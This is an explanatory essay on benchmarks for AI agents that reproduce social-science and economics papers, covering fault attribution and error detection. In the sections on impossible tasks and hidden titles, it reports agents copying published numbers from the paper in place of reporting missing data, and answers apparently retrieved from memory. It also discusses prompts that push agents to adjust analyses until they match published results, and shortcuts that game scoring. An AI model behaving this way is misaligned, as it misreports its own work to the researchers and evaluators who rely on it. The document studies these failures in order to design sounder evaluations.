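| Credit for correctly reporting failure | 93% | 72% | 26.5% |

**Keeping only verified papers** makes q zero, so the score equals a. It also helps evaluators see mistakes that strong models still make. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimise wrong labels and ambiguity. They found that leading models still failed some elementary maths problems, and that faulty labels had helped to hide these failures.

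The main drawback of using only verified papers is that they tend to be easy to work with. Siegel and colleagues thought checking about a hundred papers from scratch would be impractical, since each can take a few hours, so they used CodeOcean packages that were already known to run. They also required a file of instructions, clearly labelled output and results that varied little between runs. They saw no need for irreproducible papers because their benchmark tests only whether an agent can run the code.

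Alizadeh and colleagues searched mainly in leading general science journals and dropped any paper whose code didn't produce at least two of its main figures or tables. They acknowledge that their benchmark probably overestimates how well agents would do in practice, where packages are often incomplete or poorly documented.

Verification can also miss problems, as it did with the faulty tasks in CORE-Bench. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* describes similar trouble with the new-fields set, from which the researchers had to remove 17 of 36 candidate tasks.

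A paper that people verified under one set of conditions may be irreproducible under another. The papers that Kohler and colleagues used had passed a check in which people ran the original code and could consult the authors. The agents had only a description of the methods, and most errors came from details the papers had left out, so q wasn't zero for that task.

**Reporting the two groups separately** shows both a and b, and prevents a good result on one group from hiding a bad one on the other. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code the original papers, its overall accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.5%, but its accuracy on the ten impossible tasks fell from 100% to 63.3%. The fall had little effect on overall accuracy because those ten made up less than 5% of all tasks. If all the wrong answers on the impossible tasks were published results, b would have been about 37%, above the 28%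 needed for a reversal in the example.

This remedy requires papers that people have shown to be irreproducible, which can be hard to find. *REPRO-Bench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assembled 112 social-science papers with public reproduction reports. Of these, 92 came from the Institute for Replication's study of 110 papers, which needed 347 social scientists. Most of the 92 were largely or fully reproducible, so *REPRO-Bench* added 11 papers in which the institute's other reports had found problems, seven retracted papers and two that critics had challenged on Twitter. Even then, only 20 of the 112 papers had irreproducible main findings.

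Papers from such different sources may differ in ways that reveal the answer. For example, a model might have learned in training that a journal retracted a paper. Small groups also give imprecise results, so a perfect record on ten tasks is still compatible with a true b of about 25%. The type of failure matters because an agent may detect a missing dataset but miss a wrong number.

**Giving credit for a correct report of failure** restores the right order in the example and removes the ceiling, but it also rewards an agent for giving up. On the set with rebuilt data, an agent that rejected every paper would score 62%, slightly more than the copying system.

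The opposite shortcut, rating every paper fully reproducible, works on REPRO-Bench, where agents rate each paper from 1 (irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible). Hu and colleagues' best agent in 2025 chose the right rating 36.6% of the time. An agent that gave every paper a 4 would have scored 43%, because 4 is the right rating for 48 of the 112 papers. Evaluators can discourage both shortcuts by deducting marks for wrong verdicts and asking for evidence, such as the name of the missing file.

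Giving credit for failed reproductions also requires someone to establish which papers are irreproducible. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), a public challenge to reproduce machine-learning papers with agents, offered a prize for the best falsification or negative result, and its organisers checked the winners. According to a reply to a forum post by ProCreations, who came second, a falsified claim earned the same two points as a verified one on the main leaderboard, and 405 claims received both verdicts in different attempts. In one case, an agent tested the exact endpoint named in a mathematical result and found that the claim failed there, while another tested only values short of that endpoint and confirmed the claim. Both earned full points because the automated judge had no answer key and graded the evidence in each attempt.

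Separate reporting preserves the most information, since anyone who knows q can calculate the other totals from it, but it also requires the most checking by people. A benchmark of verified papers needs less checking and is enough to compare systems on ordinary reproduction, but it gives no estimate of b.

### Papers that are only partly reproducible

The formula treats every paper as either reproducible or irreproducible, but many papers fit neither class. In REPRO-Bench, 36 papers have minor inconsistencies or coding errors, and another eight have reporting problems such as incorrect rounding. If only the 20 papers with irreproducible main findings count as irreproducible, q is 18% and the ceiling is 82%. Counting the 44 papers with lesser problems as well raises q to 57% and lowers the ceiling to 43%.

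For the SCORE papers, too, q depends on the standard for success. When analysts made their own overall judgment, they reported success for 62% of papers, which is between the rates for precise and approximate reproduction. Benchmark designers have to estimate q with the same tolerance they use to grade the agent, or the ceiling on its score will be wrong.

Grading each claim separately solves part of the problem, because q can then be the share of irreproducible claims. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a perfect, honest system would score zero on a whole paper if even one claim were irreproducible, the same as a system that did no work.

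A single value of a is also a simplification, because agents probably do worse on papers with confusing code or vague descriptions. People are more likely to give up on those papers too, so some of the papers they classed as irreproducible may just be difficult to reproduce.

This can make an honest system look dishonest. Suppose a fifth of the 265 papers in the example, or 53, are reproducible after all. A system with a = 0.90 would reproduce about 48 of them, and evaluators would calculate b as 18% even though the system had copied nothing. To tell reproduction from copying, they would have to check whether the system's code produces the number it reported.

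## When an AI system fails to reproduce a paper, whose fault is it?

The paper and the AI system are often both at fault, because a paper can leave out a detail that the system then guesses wrongly. In the most detailed study of such failures, Kohler and colleagues traced more errors to gaps and mistakes in the papers' descriptions than to the systems. But when people checked a sample of the study's automated fault labels, they confirmed only about two thirds, so a grader who wants to know why a system failed on a particular paper needs more than such a label.

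### Re-implementing 48 papers

Kohler and colleagues tested agents on 48 papers, all of which people had already reproduced with the original code. A wrong number in the paper is therefore unlikely to explain an agent's failure.

The agents had only an extracted description of the methods, the results tables with the values removed, and the least processed data files that the analysis needed. They did not have the paper or that code. They wrote a Python script for each table, and the researchers checked the agents' logs for signs that they had looked at forbidden files.

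The researchers tested seven combinations of model and scaffold, and between 75% and 91% of each one's coefficients had the same sign as the original. Guessing that every coefficient was positive would have matched 68% of the signs. The share of coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the original ranged from just over half to just over 80%. These figures leave out the cells that agents failed to fill, so an agent that skips the hardest cells looks better than it is. The agents filled only 66% to 90% of the cells.

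GPT-5.4 had both the highest and the lowest sign agreement, with 91% in a scaffold called OpenCode and 75% in one called mini-SWE-agent. The papers were the same, so their flaws can't explain most of that gap.

Effort may explain some of it. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode ran more than twice as many commands and other actions as any other combination of model and scaffold. When an agent wrote twice as much text on a paper, its grade averaged 0.17 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5. After the researchers adjusted for the model and scaffold, the difference fell to 0.10 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Because the agents chose how much effort to make, these comparisons can't show that extra effort caused the better grades.

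### Tracing an error to its source

To find the causes of failures, Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the authors' code with the agent's code for tables graded below B. For each difference that could explain the wrong numbers, it checked whether the paper described what the authors' code did, whether the extracted description kept that information, and whether the agent followed the description. It also checked for missing data, not counting files the agent could have built from the other files.

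The invented paper on evening classes shows how the possible faults differ. Suppose its authors dropped 200 people who left the income question blank.

| What went wrong | Whose fault | In the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| The paper omits or contradicts what the code does | Paper | The authors never mention dropping the 200 people |
| A raw data file is missing | Paper | The package has no income data |
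| The extracted description omits something in the paper | Evaluator | The paper mentions the 200 people but the description doesn't |
| The agent's code departs from the description | Agent | The description mentions them but the agent keeps them in |

Kohler and colleagues attributed the largest share of differences to the first cause and the second largest to the agents. Their rules are lenient towards agents. If the description omits a detail, any reasonable choice by the agent counts as following the description. The error is then attributed to the paper if the paper also omits the detail, and otherwise to the extraction. The rules don't account for conventions that an experienced economist would know without being told.

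In one paper, a table depended on which people were Democrats, but the authors never explained the numerical party code in the data. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat and got a C for the table. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly chose 200 and got a B. In another paper, the same two agents had to guess which survey answers showed support for Democrats, and GPT-5.4 was right again. The study attributed both discrepancies to underspecification.

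People who re-implement papers run into the same problem. Raff recalled that when he failed to reproduce a machine-learning paper, the main reasons were ambiguous notation, missing steps and unstated settings. He rarely suspected that the published results were false. He was relying on memory, however, because he hadn't recorded a reason for each failure at the time.

### When a good guess hides a gap

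If both agents had guessed the party code correctly, the gap in the paper would have caused no error, so the number of errors attributed to papers depends partly on the agent. Kohler and colleagues found that stronger agents have fewer such errors, even though every agent receives the same descriptions. Suppose ten papers each omit one important detail. An agent that guesses eight of the details correctly will have two errors attributed to papers, while one that guesses five correctly will have five.

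Some correct guesses reflect skill. A third paper reported an F-statistic, a measure used in statistical tests, without stating which version it was. Claude Code used the version a Python library supplied. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode worked out by hand the version the authors' software had produced, which required some knowledge of how economists do this kind of analysis.

Choosing between party codes 100 and 200 looks more like a guess, but an agent could sometimes find the answer by comparing how many people have each code to the known sizes of the parties. If a competent person could have worked out an omitted detail from the data or from common practice, the agent shares the fault for getting it wrong.

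Chance also affects which gaps lead to failures. Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times each on 20 papers. More than 80% of tables stayed within one letter grade across the three runs. But in 25% to 32% of cases, the same coefficient differed between two runs by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. In the invented paper, where the published coefficient is 0.18, that would be a difference of at least 0.12 between two runs of the same agent on the same materials. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence about either the agent or the paper.

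### How reliable are the fault labels?

Members of the research team checked 53 differences that GPT-5.4 had flagged in six tables from four short papers. They agreed that 49 were meaningful but confirmed the fault label for only 33 of these. They rejected six labels and were unsure about the other ten.

They confirmed 11 of the 13 labels that blamed the agent, compared with 19 of the 29 that blamed the paper. This may be because checking that an agent broke an instruction means finding one line in the description, while checking that a paper omits something means searching all of it. Two team members separately rated the same 27 differences and gave the same verdict on the fault label for only 13, mainly because one of them answered "unsure" more often.

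The labels also depend on which model assigns them. Kohler and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, label 334 of the differences, and the share attributed to the agent rose from 32.6% to 44.6%. In about 74 cases, only one of the two models attributed the difference to the agent, and in about 57 of those it was Claude.

The researchers found no clear evidence that GPT-5.4, as a judge, was more lenient towards agents built on GPT models. Claude blamed the agent more often than GPT-5.4 did, by 12.8 percentage points for agents built on GPT models and 10.7 points for the others. Both judges also attributed the smallest shares of errors to the same two agents, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The labels may therefore be more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how many failures are the papers' fault.

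Similar mistakes can also get different labels. For one table, all the agents worked from the same description, and several used a simpler method than the authors' for mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through an intermediate factor. GPT-5.4 attributed Claude Code's substitution to the agent, for not following the description, but attributed several of the others to the paper, for omitting what the authors' code did.

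Language models are also poor at detecting omissions. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested how well 22 models find discrepancies between papers and their code. The best models found only 46.7% of the real discrepancies, and models had particular trouble when a paper left out a detail. GPT-5.4 had an easier task in the re-implementation study because the wrong numbers had already been identified, but the most common fault label in that study also depends on recognising omissions.

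### Verified papers and planted faults

Using verified papers rules out most wrong numbers and missing files, but only if the verification matches the agent's task. Running the original code doesn't show that someone could repeat the analysis from the written description.

The experiment with 85 human teams in *The reliability of replications* shows how large that difference can be. Two of its organisers had already reproduced the original study, each in different software. Yet only three of the 46 teams without the code got at least 95% of the results to within 1% of the original, compared with about 24 of the 39 teams that had it. Wrong published numbers therefore can't explain most of the failures without the code.

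The same experiment shows that fault depends on what information the analyst had. Some teams classified survey respondents who helped a family member at work as outside the labour force, whereas the original authors had counted them as part-time workers. The organisers treated this as an ordinary difference in procedure for teams without the code, but as a possible mistake for teams that had the code and could have checked.

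Another approach is to break a working package on purpose, so that the evaluator knows exactly what is wrong with it. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) made 130 test cases by planting common faults, alone and in combination, in five social-science studies that had reproduced fully. A repair counted only if the code ran and its output matched the original. The table shows results for one model, Qwen3-Coder, in two agent scaffolds and in a simpler set-up where it could only suggest corrections to the script.

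| Hardest type of fault in the test case | Suggestions only | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong file paths, missing packages, typos | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Missing variables, outdated packages, several syntax errors | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Missing functions or incomplete analysis code | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

Each package has a working version, so an agent's failure can't be due to a wrong published number. But deleting part of the code can make the task underspecified, because the agent has to work out the missing step from the paper, which may not describe it.

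Shah and colleagues also found that some failures disappear when a model has more information. In the suggestions-only set-up, GPT-4o repaired 42.9% of the hardest cases with only the script and the error log, and 71.4% when it also had the paper, the supporting scripts and more detailed instructions. Without that comparison, an evaluator might have blamed the model for all the original failures.

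The test also covered only five studies, which can't represent all the ways packages fail, and planted faults may be easier to repair than natural ones. The agents had only 20 minutes per case, so some attempts may have failed because time ran out.

### Using several systems on one paper

If one of several systems reproduces a result without copying it, the published number is reproducible, and the other systems must have failed for another reason. If they all fail, the cause is unclear. Suppose a paper omits four details and a system has a 70% chance of guessing each one correctly. It will get all four right only 24% of the time. Three such systems, working independently, would all fail 44% of the time even if the published result were correct.

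Real agents aren't fully independent. Kohler and colleagues found that agents' grades on the same paper agreed more than chance would predict, especially when the agents came from the same developer. Some of this agreement arises because papers differ in difficulty, but agents may also share habits that lead them to the same wrong choice. Three failures by similar agents can therefore be little more informative than one.

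### A failure within a time limit is an unfinished attempt

The longest of Raff's successful re-implementations took four and a half years, with breaks. In a follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), Raff worked out how long 90 of his 162 successes had taken. The median was 53.5 days and the mean was 218.8, counted in calendar days from start to finish rather than days of continuous work.

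If he had stopped work on every paper after 53.5 days, half of those 90 successes would have been failures. If the 90 were typical of all 162 successes, his success rate would have been about 32% instead of 63.5%, even though the papers and his ability were the same.

Raff therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the researchers know only that the patient lived at least that long. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. Raff treated his failed attempts as right-censored too, because he might have reproduced those papers if he had kept working.

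His basic model is

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here λ is the rate at which papers not yet reproduced at time t are reproduced. The baseline rate is λ₀, each x is a feature of the paper, and each β measures how strongly that feature affects the rate. If exp(β) is 2 for a feature, papers with that feature are reproduced at twice the rate at any time, other things being equal.

The multiplier was 4.46 for papers with "excellent" readability and 0.27 for those with "low" readability. If half of otherwise similar papers with a multiplier of 1 are still unreproduced at the time limit, the model predicts that about 5% of papers with excellent readability (0.5^4.46) and 83% of those with low readability (0.5^0.27) will remain unreproduced. A time limit can therefore make unclear papers look irreproducible even when more work would reproduce them.

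Those multipliers warrant some caution. Raff defined readability by how many times he had to read a paper before he could implement it, so the measure already includes some of the effort it is supposed to predict. He made all the attempts himself and had no record of how long he spent on the failures, so he assumed 218.8 days for each. Using the median instead gave similar results.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that runs out of time after minutes or hours. Its failure shows only that it hadn't succeeded yet. Giving agents longer makes a failure more informative, because they will reproduce more of the reproducible papers. But extra time helps only if the agent uses it well, and in CORE-Bench, more than doubling the budget raised the score only slightly. However long it has, an agent also can't look up a party code that is missing from both the paper and the data, although an agent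 that can see the published result could keep trying codes until one matches.

### Asking the authors

Sometimes only a paper's authors know a detail it omits. In *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges*, Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues (2021) reproduced 15 psychology articles, but needed the original authors' help for six of them. They couldn't fully reproduce another ten. For three of those, the original authors gave no substantive reply. For the other seven, some numbers still didn't match after the original authors responded.

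The replies also showed where the fault lay. In most of them, the authors supplied information that was missing or unclear in the article, and some authors reported errors in the data or code they had shared. In one case, the authors pointed out a footnote that the researchers had missed, so the mistake was the researchers'. In other cases, neither group could recover the published numbers or explain why they couldn't.

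Authors' help may make less difference in other fields. In economics, Chang and Li reproduced 33% of results without contacting authors and 43% with their help, according to *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*. Asking them also takes time, and authors forget what they did and have a stake in the verdict. Their explanation for a failed reproduction is much more convincing if applying it produces the published number.

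### A procedure for one failed paper

A grader can combine these methods as follows, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. Confirm that the numbers really disagree. Check the answer key against the paper, then compare units and rounding. Kohler and colleagues found that most of the very large discrepancies they inspected came from units, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data.
2. Check that the agent finished. If it reached a time or cost limit, record the attempt as unfinished and try again with a higher limit. Repeat completed attempts too, since a single run can fail by chance.
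3. Look for missing data. If a raw file is absent and the agent couldn't have built it from the other files, record a paper failure.
4. Run the authors' code on the data they deposited. If it doesn't produce the published number, have a second person check the software set-up and ask the authors for help. If they can't recover the number either, record a paper failure. If there is no code, ask the authors how they obtained the number, and record the cause as unresolved if nobody can reproduce it.
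5. If the code does produce the published number, find out where the agent's analysis differs. Replace the agent's steps with the authors' steps one at a time until the numbers match.
6. Check whether the agent had the information it needed for that step. If it did, record an agent failure. If the paper contains the information but the evaluator's materials don't, correct the materials and run the agent again. If the paper contradicts the code, record a paper failure.
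7. If the paper omits the information, give the agent's materials to two people who know the field, without showing them the answer. If both can work out what the authors did, record a shared failure. If neither can, and both consider the agent's choice reasonable, record a paper failure. Otherwise, record the cause as unresolved.
8. Test the explanation by giving the agent the missing detail and running it again. If it still fails, go back to step 5 and look for another cause.

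For an agent that only has to run the authors' code, the procedure usually ends at step 4. If the code works for the grader on the same machine and within the same limits, the agent is at fault.

Suppose an agent re-implements the invented paper and gets 0.16 instead of 0.18 in three completed runs. All the data are present, and the authors' code produces 0.18. The agent's code also produces 0.18 when the grader replaces its data-cleaning step with the authors' version. The authors had dropped the 200 people who didn't answer the income question, whereas the agent had filled in an average income for them.

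The paper never mentions the 200 people who gave incomplete answers. Two economists can't tell from the materials what the authors did with them, and both find the agent's choice to include them reasonable. When the grader tells the agent to drop them, the agent's result changes from 0.16 to the published 0.18. This is a paper failure, even though the published number is reproducible. If the paper and the description had both stated that the analysis used only complete answers, the agent's original 0.16 would have been an agent failure.

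Doing all this for every failed paper would take a lot of work. Hardwicke and colleagues estimated that reproducibility checks took a median of seven hours of active work each, and some took as long as 30. Evaluators with many failures to explain could instead apply the full procedure to a random sample and report what share had each cause and what share remained unresolved.

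## Can a system tell when a result cannot be reproduced?

AI agents can usually tell that data are missing, as long as they can't see the published result. When they have the paper, they sometimes copy its result instead of reporting that data are missing. Newer systems also find errors in published papers, but they raise so many flags that a flag alone is weak evidence against a paper.

### Ten tasks with missing data

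The most direct test is a small part of SocSci-Repro-Bench, a social-science benchmark from Alizadeh and colleagues. Of its 221 tasks, 211 have verified answers. An agent might have to report a coefficient, say whether an effect is significant or find the largest effect in a chart. The researchers ran each analysis manually three times and dropped any result that varied, including one that came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38.

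For the other ten tasks, some materials are missing, so the correct answer is "No Data". One of these tasks comes from a study of people who cheat on surveys. The deposited data cover the study's German sample but not its American one. An agent can work out that 23.6% of the German respondents cheated at least once, but it can't work out the American figure.

The question lists "No Data" as a possible answer. At least some of the solvable tasks do too, so the option doesn't reveal that data is missing. But an agent that sees it knows data may be missing, which makes the task easier than checking an ordinary paper.

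Given the code and data but not the paper, Claude Code answered 93.4% of all tasks correctly and Codex answered 62.1%. Both answered all ten impossible tasks correctly in every run.

Codex also produced no answer for 17.8% of tasks, or about 39, often because it couldn't install a package or repair a file path. All of those tasks were solvable, so if a user had treated each missing answer as a sign that the result couldn't be reproduced, only ten of 49 warnings would have been correct. An agent that checks papers therefore has to distinguish missing data from its own failure to run the code.

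Some of those failures depended on the instructions. With the same prompt as Claude Code, Codex scored 47.2%. It reached 62.1% after the researchers added advice on fixing software and file paths.

### When the agent can see the published result

When Alizadeh and colleagues added each paper's PDF to the package, Codex's accuracy on the ten impossible tasks fell from 100% to 90.0%, and Claude Code's fell by more, to 63.3%. The wrong answers tended to be numbers from the paper.

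The survey question is an example. Without the paper, an agent searches the package, finds no American data and has no number to report. With the paper, it can look up the published proportion, which is already in the required form. Looking up the number would be right in most question-answering tasks, but it is worthless as a check on the paper, because the copied number would match the paper whatever the missing data contained.

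In a third condition, the agents had the paper and a prompt that told them to try other defensible ways of analysing the data and keep whichever results came nearest to the published ones. An agent with these instructions could add control variables or leave out groups of people until some combination gave the published number, then present that analysis as a successful reproduction.

The table separates the solvable tasks from the impossible ones. The figures for the solvable tasks follow from the overall scores.

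| What the agent had | Claude Code, 211 solvable tasks | Codex, 211 solvable tasks | Claude Code, 10 impossible tasks | Codex, 10 impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 96% | 64% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Code, data, paper and prompt to match it | 95% | 75% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Ten tasks is a very small sample. Each agent attempted them three times, giving 30 answers per condition. Claude Code's 63.3% means 11 wrong answers, which could come from as few as four tasks. Codex's 90.0% means three wrong answers, which could all come from one task. The test shows that agents sometimes copy a visible answer, but it gives only a rough idea of how often.

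The effect of the prompt is even less certain. Alizadeh and colleagues describe Claude Code's accuracy as falling from 100% to 70.0%, but the 100% comes from runs without the paper. With the prompt, Claude Code gave two more correct answers than in the runs that included the paper, and Codex gave nine fewer, so the prompt seems to have harmed only Codex.

The same prompt helped Codex on the solvable tasks. It gave no answer on only 0.5% of all tasks, down from 12.2% when it had the paper alone. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that a clear goal made it keep working through errors. It may instead have copied the published numbers for tasks it couldn't complete, which would earn marks on the solvable tasks because those numbers are correct.

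The scores slightly support the first explanation. In all three conditions, about 75% of the answers Codex gave were correct. If it had copied all the extra answers accurately, that share should have risen to nearly 80%. To settle the question, evaluators would have to trace each answer back to the code that produced it.

### Hiding which paper it is

An agent that recognises a study may also know its published result without having the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this on the 28 social-science papers in CORE-Bench, whose packages normally show the title and authors. Claude Code and Codex both answered all 54 tasks correctly when those details were visible. With the title and authors removed, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

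Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the perfect scores came partly from retrieving answers instead of running the analysis. Codex's results fit this explanation. With titles hidden, it lost 23.5 percentage points and produced no answer on 16.7% of tasks. If Codex had been running the authors' code all along, hiding a title shouldn't have stopped the code from working.

But the missing names may not explain the whole drop. Removing names can mean editing files, and a careless edit could break a script. When the researchers anonymised the packages for SocSci-Repro-Bench, they also deleted saved result files. If they did the same here, the agents lost a second source of answers. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* found CORE-Bench tasks that an agent could answer from an existing file.

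The agents seldom seem to recognise anonymised papers. When the researchers asked them to identify the 54 anonymised papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench, Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for only six, and Codex for none. Claude Code's benchmark accuracy was 93.3% on papers published before its training data ended and 96.2% on later ones, and Codex's was almost the same for both groups. Memory is unlikely to account for most of the correct answers, though a model could still remember an occasional coefficient.

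Benchmark designers can hide the paper from the agent, but anyone checking the paper must eventually compare the agent's result with the published one. A simple precaution is to have the agent submit its own numbers before it sees the paper's results.

### Rating papers and testing claims

*REPRO-Bench* gives agents a paper, its replication package and a list of its main findings all at once, and asks them to rate the paper's reproducibility. The best agent tested in 2025 did worse than it would have by giving every paper the top rating. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because Hu and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4o.

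Alizadeh and colleagues object that an agent with access to the paper may adjust its analysis until its results match the paper's. They also argue that a rating for all the main findings mixes the quality of the package with the agent's ability to run it. These are good reasons not to use REPRO-Bench to measure technical skill. But a journal screening submissions would need an agent that could both run a package and judge its quality, and REPRO-Bench is closer to that task than a test with only verified results.

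ReplicatorBench tests whether an agent can judge a claim using new data. Of the 39 claims that Nguyen and colleagues took from SCORE, 20 met the criterion for success in the human replications and 19 did not, so an agent that always answered "met" would be right only 51% of the time. With so few claims, an agent would need to get about 26 right, or two thirds, for us to be fairly confident that it wasn't guessing.

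Each attempt has three stages:

- **Extraction.** The agent records 24 pieces of information about the original study, including its claim, data, method and results, and searches for new data where they might exist online.
- **Generation.** The agent fills in a 30-item plan, prepares the software and runs the analysis. In the easy version it receives code, and in the hard version it has to write its own.
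- **Interpretation.** The agent compares the new result with the original and applies the usual significance criterion.

This process produces 3,128 graded items, but only 39 are final verdicts. An agent could earn most of the partial credit by describing studies and writing plans well, and still be wrong about every claim. Nguyen and colleagues therefore need their separate comparison of the agents' verdicts with the human teams' verdicts.

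In tests, agents using four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, could design and run the analyses but struggled to find new data. Current models may be better at this, but some difficulty will remain because an agent can't search the whole web. It can establish that a dataset is missing from a replication package by inspecting every file, but its failure to find suitable data online doesn't mean that none exists.

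Nguyen and colleagues also compared running code in its original language, such as R, with translating it into Python. The translated code crashed less often, but translation could lose information and lead to incorrect output. Translation may therefore be the worse choice for judging claims, because a crash is easy to notice, while a wrong coefficient can lead to a wrong verdict without anyone realising.

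### Discrepancies in 3,460 economics articles

*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, September 2026) describes a language-model workflow that was run on 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals, about 30 times as many papers as analysts assessed in SCORE's reproducibility study. The workflow repeated the original calculations, compared the results with the published ones, and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles, or 78%. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which does not endorse the results.

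Schwartz and colleagues' 78% is the share of articles for which the workflow flagged a discrepancy in the article itself or in its online appendix. It is not the share with wrong conclusions, because a small mismatch in an appendix table counts the same as a wrong headline coefficient. The figure also doesn't show whether the cause was an error in the paper, a faulty package or a mistake by the workflow.

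The workflow's own mistakes could affect the 78% a lot. Schwartz and colleagues use reproduction partly to check whether the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, so some discrepancies may be errors in that interpretation. They were still revising the workflow as they learned from individual cases, and had done less of the computing for appendices than for the articles. To turn the 78% into an error rate, we would need to know how many flags a person would confirm after checking them, and how many of those affect a main result.

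We should also expect a high percentage when so many numbers are checked. The papers in Kohler and colleagues' study averaged about 300 table cells each. If every cell had an independent 0.5% chance of a discrepancy, a paper with 300 cells would have a 78% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). Checking only three cells per paper would flag 1.5% of papers. Real discrepancies tend to cluster, because one wrong variable can change a whole table, but checking more results will still raise the share of papers flagged.

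*Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) shows how much a narrower target can change the results. Its workflow tried to reproduce up to three results from each of 92 studies that used a statistical method called two-stage least squares. It succeeded for 87% of the studies and failed on the rest because their replication materials were incomplete. People had already verified at least one result in 67 of the studies, so the set was probably easier than a random sample. Even so, most of the gap between 13% and 78% could come from differences in what the two projects counted.

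Schwartz and colleagues also tested robustness by checking how much results depend on individual observations. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Such a change can matter less than it sounds. If the invented paper reported a coefficient of 0.01 for a minor variable, removing one employee might change it to 0.03, a 200% change that would not affect the paper's conclusion.

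*AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes an account from *The Economist* of another exercise, which gives a better idea of how many flagged problems are serious. *The Economist* worked with Refine, a company that verifies research. Refine randomly selected 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person then looked over the results for serious errors.

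The review flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only ten papers, or one in ten, had at least one grave error. If each of those ten had just one, grave errors made up about one flag in 400. The other flags concerned matters such as interpretation and inconsistencies between tables and text. The share of papers with any flag is therefore a poor guide to how many have a serious problem. One in ten is still a worrying rate for papers that had passed review at leading journals, although the rate depends on what Refine considered grave.

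### People with and without ChatGPT

The Institute for Replication has compared people and AI systems directly. For *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a social-science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose two robustness checks.

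Human-only teams couldn't use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. Members of AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and weren't allowed to read the paper or look at its data and code themselves. The organisers had already reproduced the selected results, so a team's failure to reproduce one couldn't be due to a wrong number in the paper. The organisers also knew of undisclosed coding errors in the papers.

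| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |

AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. An error counted as major if it could, in principle, affect the claim, for example by changing the outcome variable. The difference in major errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in minor errors could be. A team's success at reproducing a published number is therefore a poor guide to whether it will notice that something is wrong with that number.

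The trial can't show why the AI-assisted teams missed more errors. They may have relied too much on ChatGPT or spent time on prompts instead of reading code. Teams with more AI experience seemed to find errors faster, but those groups were too small for firm conclusions.

The AI-led teams didn't raise detectably more false alarms than the others. However, many of them reported no errors, which left little opportunity for false alarms. Their main problem was missing real errors. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues also interviewed some participants, who described invented file paths, overconfident answers and long attempts to fix code that didn't work.

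These results are weak evidence about agents in late 2026, because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window and people had to pass files and error messages back and forth. The researchers call the AI-led results a lower bound. They argue that even a 37% success rate could be useful for screening papers that nobody would otherwise check, since reproducing one economics paper costs about $365. But 22 of the 35 AI-led teams failed on results that people had already reproduced, so a person would have had to repeat the work before concluding anything about those papers.

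The Institute for Replication's *Games & Events* page lists a newer event, the online "Forensic AI Games" on sport and exercise research, scheduled for 2 November 2026. For now, the best recent evidence on error detection comes from tests of AI systems working alone.

### Better detection and false alarms

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tests how well AI systems find known errors in papers that evaluate public policies. Its main measure is recall, the share of the errors that a system detects. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, had a recall of around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% on test cases with a single error. The lowest price for a recall of 50% fell about 90-fold in a year.

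This is much better than the AI-led teams did in 2024, although the two tests used different papers and errors. But a system could reach 100% recall by flagging every sentence, so we also need to know its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so we don't have a precision figure for the model that scored 99%.

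A dispute in astrophysics shows why that figure matters. In November 2026, an X user announced in a widely shared post that they had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 major errors in published papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that the project screened about 50,000 papers only for problems such as plagiarism and retractions. The 872 "errors" came from a closer look at 659 papers.

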